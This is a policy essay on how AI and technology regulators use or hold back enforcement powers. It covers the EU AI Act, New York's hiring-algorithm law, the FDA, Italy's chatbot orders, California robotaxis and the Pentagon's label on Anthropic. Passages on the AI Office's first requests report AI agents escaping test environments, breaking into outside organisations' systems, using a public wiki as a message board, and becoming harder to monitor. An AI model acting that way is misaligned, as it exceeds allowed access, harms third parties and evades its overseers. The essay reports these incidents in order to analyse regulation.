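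The Act's powers to investigate and to order products off the market appear not to apply until 2 August 2026. *Article 113*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as amended, sets that date for everything in the Act unless the article gives another. It gives earlier dates for the bans, the chapter on governance and most of the chapter on penalties, but none for Chapter IX, which contains these powers.

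| Part of the Act | What it contains | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter II | The original eight bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Chapter V | Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Chapter VII | Duty of member states to appoint authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| Chapter XII, except Article 101 | Penalties that member states set, including those for breaking Article 5 | 2 August 2025 |
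| Chapter IX | Authorities' powers over AI systems, and the Commission's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 101 | The Commission's fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Two additions to Article 5 | Bans on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

For a year, therefore, the Act provided for fines without giving national authorities the means to investigate. A country could perhaps have used investigative powers from its own law, so the earlier date has some basis, but the Commission's date better reflects when most regulators could act.

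The same gap existed for models. Their providers had duties from August 2025, but the Commission said at the time that it could penalise providers only from August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, so an older model that falls short of the rules today may not yet be in breach.

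The bans therefore went without effective enforcement under the Act for eighteen months, including the year after member states had to appoint authorities. This makes it much less surprising that, as the Future of Privacy Forum found, nobody had announced any enforcement a year after the bans began. Firms still faced some constraints in the meantime, because data protection authorities had already used the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, against some of the same practices.

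### National authorities and the AI Office

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for supervising AI, according to a European Parliament briefing described in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The count is a rough measure of readiness, because a country might have appointed authorities without notifying the Commission, or named a body with no staff.

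In May 2026 the European Commission reported that countries were still designating their authorities. When enforcement began in August, it did not say how many had done so, but noted that success would depend on member states giving those authorities adequate resources.

Denmark had still not decided that month who would supervise the Act's new transparency rules, which require companies to label deepfakes, among other things. A bill to settle this had lapsed when the country held an election in March, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, pointed out that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Andreas Holbak Espersen, digital director of an industry association, also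 objected, saying that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to get guidance from an authority.

Some countries have divided enforcement of the bans among many bodies. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 assigned the bans as they apply to financial services to the central bank, the ban on reading employees' emotions to the Workplace Relations Commission, and parts of the rest to the media and data protection regulators. Specialist regulators may understand their own industries better, but each will see few cases, and a firm looking for signs of enforcement will have to watch several of them.

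*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. About the same number of providers received requests for information the next month. The July amendments urge the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only in a recital, which explains the law but is not binding.

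No authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under Article 5 by early December 2026. Several websites describe orders from January 2026, but they do not cite any regulator's decision or announcement, and Chapter IX did not yet apply. The Commission's review of the bans, published in May, mentions no such orders and quotes member states' representatives on the lack of practical experience.

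Authorities may have begun work they have not announced. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. They may have discussed live investigations or merely how to set up an office.

### The first questions to AI companies

The AI Office used its new powers over models within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose company represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers a letter titled "Simple request for information" on 24 August 2026. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. In the letter, the Office assumed that providers had used their year of preparation to write the documents the Act requires and to check whether their models posed a systemic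 risk. It asked extra questions of providers whose models posed such a risk.

Two incidents that summer had given the AI Office more to ask about. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei, the Parliament's negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports.

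The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said at the briefing where he mentioned recalls that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He also said the Act was "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites an account that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Without the report's date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported late or whether the Commission was overlooking a breach.

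In October, the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said the questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape. Euronews then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026).

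The Commission asked both companies more questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes.

These questions became more specific over three months, but the Commission announced no measure stronger than a request for information, so it remained near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model since September, though it is unclear whether the Commission used Article 92 to obtain access.

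In an open letter to EU leaders, three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of sanctions, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. This second request may be more useful, because a provider has little to fear from a severe sanction if the Office cannot find out whether the provider's answers are true.

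### Whether the Act covers testing

The Commission may not have the power to punish the summer's incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Both companies were testing their models when the incidents occurred, so on this reading the models were not yet products that the Act regulates.

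The argument is weaker if the model was already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If customers in the EU could already use Sol, a later test came after its release. OpenAI could answer that the version it tested differed from the one it sold, and a court would then have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

Another objection is that, under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another organisation's computers is operating in the real world. But the company had meant to run a closed test, and the guidelines, which are not binding, were written for Article 5.

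Article 55 probably gives the Commission its best reply. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. This duty would mean very little if the exemption covered everything a company does before release. A court would have to reconcile the two articles, and the outcome is uncertain.

The Commission can ask how a company secures a model that is already on sale, and it does not first have to prove that the Act covers the test. Fining the company for the incident itself would risk the kind of narrow court ruling that Black's enforcers feared.

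### The ban on AI-made intimate images

The EU's newest bans began with a public scandal in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Most member states had seen no need to add to Article 5 when the AI Office consulted them in 2025. But in May 2026 lawmakers and member states agreed to ban systems that make such images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57.

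Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the ban on intimate images "an outright ban" in the Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is nearly true for apps made to undress people, but a general image tool is banned only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The European Parliament and Council's examples of such measures include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Users break the law only if they use a tool to make the banned material. The ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, so it leaves out cartoons and images of invented people.

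Providers had more than four months between the law's publication in July and the start of the ban on 2 December, but there is little sign that they used the time to change their products. In July, The Next Web reported on an audit by the research group AI Forensics of small image apps hosted on Hugging Face. Only 3 per cent of the apps moderated their output, although Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual images made without consent. Another audit now would show whether the law had achieved more than those rules.

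NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban began. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted them for Green members of the European Parliament. Together the sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, including more than 6 million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who had been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

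The count is better evidence about the operators than about the regulators, who could not fairly be expected to close the sites within hours. The operators had known the date for months and had evidently decided that they could ignore it, at least until somebody acted. The one site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. Its owners may have expected an authority inside the EU to reach them easily, but one site is very little evidence, and it may have closed for another reason.

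The maximum fine also deters such operators much less than the headline figure of 35 million euros would. A small company whose whole turnover is 2 million euros a year from a nudification site could be fined at most 7 per cent of that, or 140,000 euros, and only if a regulator found it. Under the deterrence condition, it would be expected to carry on. An authority would have a better chance of stopping it by cutting off its customers.

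The Commission seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day of the ban. The Commission asked how nudification apps reach people through these services and what the companies had done to limit this. It made these requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which it already enforces against the largest platforms. Apple and Google can remove an app without losing much, as they showed with TikTok. They have less influence over a site that users reach by typing in its address.

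The AI Office appears to have jurisdiction over Grok, because xAI builds it on its own model and it is part of the social network X. But national authorities are responsible for most of the sites, including any stand-alone site that runs on someone else's model. Some of these authorities have barely begun work. Ireland's AI office, for example, was only five months old when the ban began.

### Measuring deterrence after four months

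Firms should have inferred nothing about regulators' willingness to act from the lack of enforcement before August 2026, because regulators did not yet have the Act's powers. Some firms may still have concluded that regulators were unwilling, especially if their lawyers believed that authorities could enforce the bans from August 2025.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor test of whether the power to recall a model deters companies. Neither company wanted its agents to break into other organisations, so a threat could only have worked by making the companies more careful beforehand. Their willingness to volunteer documents might show respect for the Commission's powers, or only a wish to look responsible after the embarrassment of that summer. The answers they gave in private would be more revealing, particularly if they described precautions that the companies had once thought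 too expensive but adopted after August.

The number of public training summaries is a better measure. Larger providers were still hesitant about them in March 2026, and if many more providers have published one by the summer of 2027, the Commission's new powers will probably be part of the reason. But the first formal requests came only three weeks after the new powers, so a count of summaries could not separate the effect of holding a power from the effect of starting to use it.

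The nudification sites may provide the clearest evidence, because they are breaking the ban in public and researchers can track their visitors by country. About 16 per cent of the ten sites' visits in October came from the EU. If that share falls over the next few months while traffic elsewhere holds steady, the ban, or the pressure on app stores and search engines, is probably having an effect. If the share doesn't change and new sites appear, operators have presumably concluded that nobody will stop them. Researchers would have to leave Britain out of the comparison, since it plans its own ban by the end of the year, and follow smaller sites in case users move to them. They would also need to allow for users who hide their location, because this would make the ban look more effective than it was.

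## AI regulators that acted and AI regulators that did not

Several regulators outside the AI Act have had years to use their powers over AI. New York City has had a law on hiring algorithms since 2023 but has seldom enforced it, and the FDA has announced that it will leave much health software unregulated. Italy's privacy regulator has ordered three chatbot companies to stop processing Italians' data, and California has suspended one driverless car company and barred another from freeways. The regulators that acted mostly chose companies that had just had a very public failure and could switch off a product remotely. Any difference in how firms behaved under active and passive regulators may come partly from how the active ones chose their cases.

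### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 1,500 dollars per violation per day.

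For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 had to post an audit.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to publish that decision. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it uses no AI, has an exempt tool or is breaking the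 law.

The 18 audits could therefore reflect either excellent or dismal compliance. The table assumes that every employer that posted an audit had to.

| Share of the 391 employers using a covered tool | Number covered | Share of those that posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 90% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 25% | 98 | 18% |
| 60% | 235 | 8% |

Employers had reasons to decide they were exempt. An audit costs money, and one that showed a tool favouring white applicants might invite a discrimination claim. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that, according to lawyers, several clients put audits aside after the city settled its definition in April 2023, on the grounds that humans were sufficiently involved in their decisions. Some of those clients were surely right, but the city had no routine way to find out which.

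Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had stopped using the tools, although the city had not brought any enforcement actions, and that about 25 companies had filed audits. The withdrawals are some evidence that an unused power can deter. But an employer that has given up its algorithm also publishes nothing, so the students could not have told it from one that was ignoring the law.

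In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper. One company could account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. The difference suggests that the department could miss breaches even at companies it examined. Its officials had a workbook for such reviews and access to advice from the city's technology office, but used neither.

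The department also checked the wrong employers. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies it reviewed had already published audits. These employers had at least tried to comply, while the worst breaches were probably among employers that had published nothing.

For those employers, the city relied on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, few people would have called, since candidates rejected by an undisclosed algorithm usually do not know it exists.

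The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding breaches without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the auditors had found.

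The city has since become more threatening. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and the mayor gave it more money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, before the department contacts them. Law firms earn money from worried clients, but this advice is still quite different from what employers were getting in 2023. If many more audits now appear before the department has fined anyone, employers will have responded to the threat of enforcement alone.

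### Health software and the FDA

The FDA has told software developers in advance which rules it will not enforce. Under American law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, and many devices need the agency's permission before they can be sold. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can check the basis for its advice. For more than a decade, the FDA has said that it will not enforce device rules against many low-risk health apps.

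In January 2026 the FDA extended its general nonenforcement policy to some software that gives a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Its earlier guidance had treated such software as a device. The FDA now generally will not enforce the rules against this software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

The FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products at the same time. Six months earlier it had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that the band's blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. WHOOP disagreed publicly and kept the feature. The new guidance allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure if their makers offer the estimate only for wellness. Other firms could reasonably conclude that WHOOP had benefited from keeping the feature despite the warning, although the FDA may have changed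 its mind about the risk.

General chatbots are harder to classify, because whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested how far a chatbot's output can depart from its stated purpose. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device, then presented them with medical scenarios. The models kept to the criteria when asked about preventive care, but in emergency scenarios they often gave specific diagnoses or treatment advice that the FDA would regard as a device function.

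The study shows what the models can be led to do, but not that their makers broke the law. A company that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for diagnosis can argue that it never intended a medical use. As in New York, the missing document, here an FDA authorisation, may indicate either an exemption or a breach that nobody has pursued.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and her colleagues put the same medical questions to successive models. The share of answers with a warning that the model was not a doctor fell from about 26 per cent in 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025, a period in which the FDA left chatbots alone. Deterrence theory would predict this if developers had stopped worrying about the agency. But the models had also become more accurate, and users find repeated warnings tiresome, so developers might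 have dropped them under a stricter regulator too.

### Italy's orders against chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used emergency powers under the GDPR against three chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It issued a similar order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 and against DeepSeek on 30 January 2025.

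OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. The Garante conditionally suspended its ban on 11 April, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training and had begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. The ban had brought about these changes in four weeks without a fine.

OpenAI may have been slower to comply with the Garante's demands once the service was back. One condition was a public information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, more than two weeks after ChatGPT's return. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running it, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard the company's appeal. If the accusation was correct, OpenAI met the conditions for restoring the service but neglected one that was due afterwards. A regulator that lifts a ban in exchange for promises gives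 up much of its influence over whether the firm keeps them.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a new six-month campaign. It alleged several other breaches, including training models without first identifying a legal basis. The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision a year later.

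The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order because it held that the Garante should have transferred its whole case against OpenAI to Ireland, not because of how OpenAI had handled Italians' data. Under the GDPR, a company whose main EU base is in one country deals mostly with that country's regulator. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, and three weeks later the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the court disagreed. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

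After the judgment, the Garante can probably still halt a chatbot overnight, because the court noted that any national authority may take provisional measures when it needs to act urgently. But it could not sustain an ordinary fine more than three years after the events. This reverses the enforcement pyramid, in which regulators use milder sanctions before severe ones.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That leaves out the 5 million euro fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the maker of Replika. The Garante had relaxed its order against Replika in June 2023, again on conditions, but found two years later that the app's age checks were still deficient. Luka, too, seems to have done enough to get the order relaxed without fully fixing the problem.

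DeepSeek was less cooperative, telling the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day before the order, though Italians could reportedly still reach its website. The order had much less effect on DeepSeek, which had no European office and little interest in Italian approval.

These orders also did little to make the next company more careful. When the Garante acted against Replika, it objected, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages. Eight weeks later it made the same complaint about ChatGPT. In the simple signalling model, one ban should convince every firm that the regulator is willing to act, but companies may not notice when a medium-sized country bans a companion app. They may also not care much, because losing the Italian market for four weeks costs a global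 company little. The expected penalty is therefore low even if a ban is certain.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company's cars were not safe and that it had misrepresented safety information.

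After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that August, the DMV had asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise had agreed. The suspension was a second and much heavier sanction within ten weeks, in line with the escalation in an enforcement pyramid.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days after the suspension, though the DMV's order covered only California. It then recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was not the only cause, since Cruise was also losing a great deal of money and had badly damaged its relations with federal regulators. But rivals could see that a driverless car company might not survive losing its permit and its regulators' trust.

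Waymo, the largest of those rivals, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its cars began driving into sections that were closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles. Although the state had not yet barred Waymo from freeways, the company stopped using them in May 2026 while it updated its software, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported.

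Waymo voluntarily gave up a popular service and kept its permit, as a firm might if it had learned from Cruise. But federal officials were already investigating its software, and any careful company would worry about a robotaxi hitting a road worker, so the decision cannot be credited entirely to the DMV's unused powers.

After the pause, Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). More of its cars then entered construction zones, and one tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and changed the company's permit to keep them off California's freeways.

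Like Cruise, Waymo went further than its regulator required. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The cars run much the same software everywhere, so if one had killed somebody on a Texas freeway a week after California called them a hazard, Waymo would have found it very hard to defend itself in court.

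Waymo's cars continued to use city streets during the freeway ban, as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) notes, and were giving more than half a million rides a week there. A limited ban like this avoids the difficulty Braithwaite saw with television licences. Officials who would hesitate to strand hundreds of thousands of passengers can keep cars off freeways with much less political risk, so companies have more reason to believe they would impose such a ban again. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that give the agency more enforcement tools and more data from companies.

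### Separating deterrence from the ban itself

The firms that faced a ban changed their conduct within days, while New York's employers changed theirs slowly if at all. But a ban stops the banned conduct whether or not it deters anyone. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, cannot enter a construction zone on a California freeway if they are kept off the freeway. The contrast therefore does not show that using a power works and holding it in reserve fails.

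The kind of product also affects how fast a firm can respond. OpenAI could block a whole country from its servers. To comply, a New York employer has to work out what its recruiters do with a vendor's score, hire an auditor and wait for the results. Employers would have responded more slowly than OpenAI even if the city had fined them vigorously from the first day.

Timing creates another bias, because regulators usually act after an especially bad run of incidents. Suppose a company has an average of two incidents a month, varying by chance between none and five, and the regulator intervenes after a month with five. The next month will probably be better even if the intervention has no effect, so comparing the months before and after would attribute a chance improvement to the regulator.

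The best evidence of deterrence is therefore a change in behavior at firms or in places that an order does not cover. The evidence from California is fairly good, since both companies withdrew service in states that had not asked them to. The evidence from Italy is mixed. OpenAI let people across Europe object to the use of their data, but only Italians got the age check that Italy had demanded. In New York, the employers that gave up their tools before anyone had been punished are the clearest sign of deterrence, but nobody has counted them.

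Researchers would benefit from knowing which cases regulators considered and dropped. The Garante presumably looked at other chatbots, and the DMV receives reports on every company it licenses. Researchers could say much more about what difference an order makes if they could compare firms that narrowly avoided one with firms that only just received one, as Johnson did with OSHA's press releases.

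### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon used a rare power to label Anthropic, an American AI company, a risk to the security of its supply chain. American law lets the government exclude suppliers that it considers such a risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that officials typically reserve the label for companies from countries that the United States views as adversaries. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, and applied the label for a reason other than a defect in the product.

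The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to MeriTalk, but others can still buy them.

The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, regards this as the central point and thinks the court was right to accept it. On this view, the supplier's motive is irrelevant because a commander whose software does not carry out an order has the same problem whether the supplier is hostile or acting on principle.

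Anthropic answers that the government was punishing it for its views. Its lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude if it did not meet the Pentagon's needs, and that the law required officials to look for less intrusive measures first. Anthropic also says it did not get the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Its brief states that the formal determination was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

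The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon issued two designations under different laws and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one on 26 March and criticised the Pentagon in her ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August the California court ruled for Anthropic again, finding that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

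The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge to the other designation, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it.

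On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

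Other companies can draw conclusions before the outcome is known. They will learn that a supplier should not keep the ability to restrict what the military does with its model if they accept the government's account, or that they should not refuse the Pentagon's demands if they accept Anthropic's. Either way, limits on military use have become riskier for a company that wants defence work. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what else might count as a risk.

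Neither lesson gives a company a reason to make its product safer. A threat of sanctions deters a firm from breaking a rule only to the extent that breaking it makes a sanction more likely. Suppose a ban would cost a firm 100 and a breach would earn it 10. If the regulator bans a fifth of the firms that break the rule and none that comply, a breach adds 20 to a firm's expected penalty, so the firm complies.

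Now suppose firms come to believe that the regulator favours its friends. A friendly firm expects a 5 per cent chance of a ban if it breaks the rule and none if it complies. A firm that is out of favour expects a 22 per cent chance if it breaks the rule and 15 per cent if it complies. A breach adds only 5 to the first firm's expected penalty and 7 to the second's, so both would break the rule. The second firm fears the regulator more than before, but complying no longer reduces its risk enough to be worth the cost.

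The Pentagon is a customer, so companies may not expect a safety regulator to act as it does. The California DMV's credibility probably does not depend on what the Secretary of War does. The credibility of any future federal regulator of AI models is at greater risk, because its first ban could look like another dispute between a company and the administration, even if the model were plainly unsafe.

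The designation showed that the government is willing to use a drastic power against a leading American AI company, which many people would have doubted a year earlier. Anthropic kept its two exclusions and went to court, as firms that see a sanction as unjust tend to do. Its competitors had less at stake in the principle and could avoid the same treatment by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. Researchers could look for this deterrent effect on competitors by comparing their published rules on military use before and after March 2026, although the contract terms would be better evidence.

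## How long disuse weakens a power in court

Like firms, American judges sometimes draw conclusions from a regulator's inaction. They may treat an agency's long failure to claim a power as evidence that Congress never granted it. They may also object when an agency suddenly condemns conduct it had ignored for decades.

Disuse does not repeal a clear prohibition. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the Supreme Court held that officials could still prosecute a Washington restaurant under a law from the 1870s for refusing to serve Black customers, even though the law had gone unenforced for decades. Disuse is more likely to hurt an agency in court when its statute is unclear about what the agency may do.

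### Twenty-five years without a claim

*Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a candy maker that sold "break and take" packages, in which the amount a buyer received depended on chance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a 1914 law against "unfair methods of competition in commerce", had already ordered some 120 competitors to stop selling such packages across state lines. It then ordered Bunte Brothers to stop selling them within Illinois, because these sales put out-of-state firms at a disadvantage.

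The Court ruled against the FTC. "Commerce" in the law meant trade between states, and Justice Felix Frankfurter did not think the words naturally covered sales inside one state. He added that the FTC had claimed no such power for a quarter of a century, although its officials would presumably have been alert to any power they had. In 1935 it had also asked Congress, unsuccessfully, for express authority over transactions "affecting" commerce. Frankfurter accepted that a power Congress has actually granted "cannot evaporate through lack of administrative exercise". He treated the disuse only as evidence of whether Congress had granted the power.

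Justice William Douglas, dissenting with two others, thought the disuse was irrelevant because agencies have many practical reasons to delay. He also pointed out that the FTC had argued for a similar power in court as early as 1921. Frankfurter gave that argument little weight because the FTC's lawyers had apparently made it without supporting findings from the agency.

A judge should infer more from disuse the more likely it is that an agency with the power would have claimed it by now. Suppose a judge starts with an even chance that Congress granted the power, and assumes that no agency claims a power it lacks. If an agency with the power would have had an 80 per cent chance of claiming it by now, the failure to claim it lowers the probability that Congress granted it to 17 per cent. If the problem is recent and the chance of a claim was only 20 per cent, the probability falls only to 44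 per cent. On this reasoning, a regulator facing a new technology has a good excuse for not having claimed a power earlier, but later courts have not always accepted it.

### The FDA's denials about tobacco

An agency can harm itself more by denying that it has a power than by not using it. In 1996 the FDA decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to protect minors. Tobacco companies challenged the rules and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

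The FDA and its predecessor had maintained since 1914 that they had no authority over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it. In 1972 the FDA's commissioner testified that only Congress could ban cigarettes. When campaigners petitioned the agency in 1977 to regulate them, it refused and defended the refusal in court. From 1965 Congress passed six laws on tobacco and health, on matters such as warning labels and broadcast advertising. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded that Congress had relied on what the FDA told it and had "effectively ratified" the agency's position. She wrote that the Court's decision did not rest on Congress's rejection of bills to give the FDA authority, or on the agency's change of mind.

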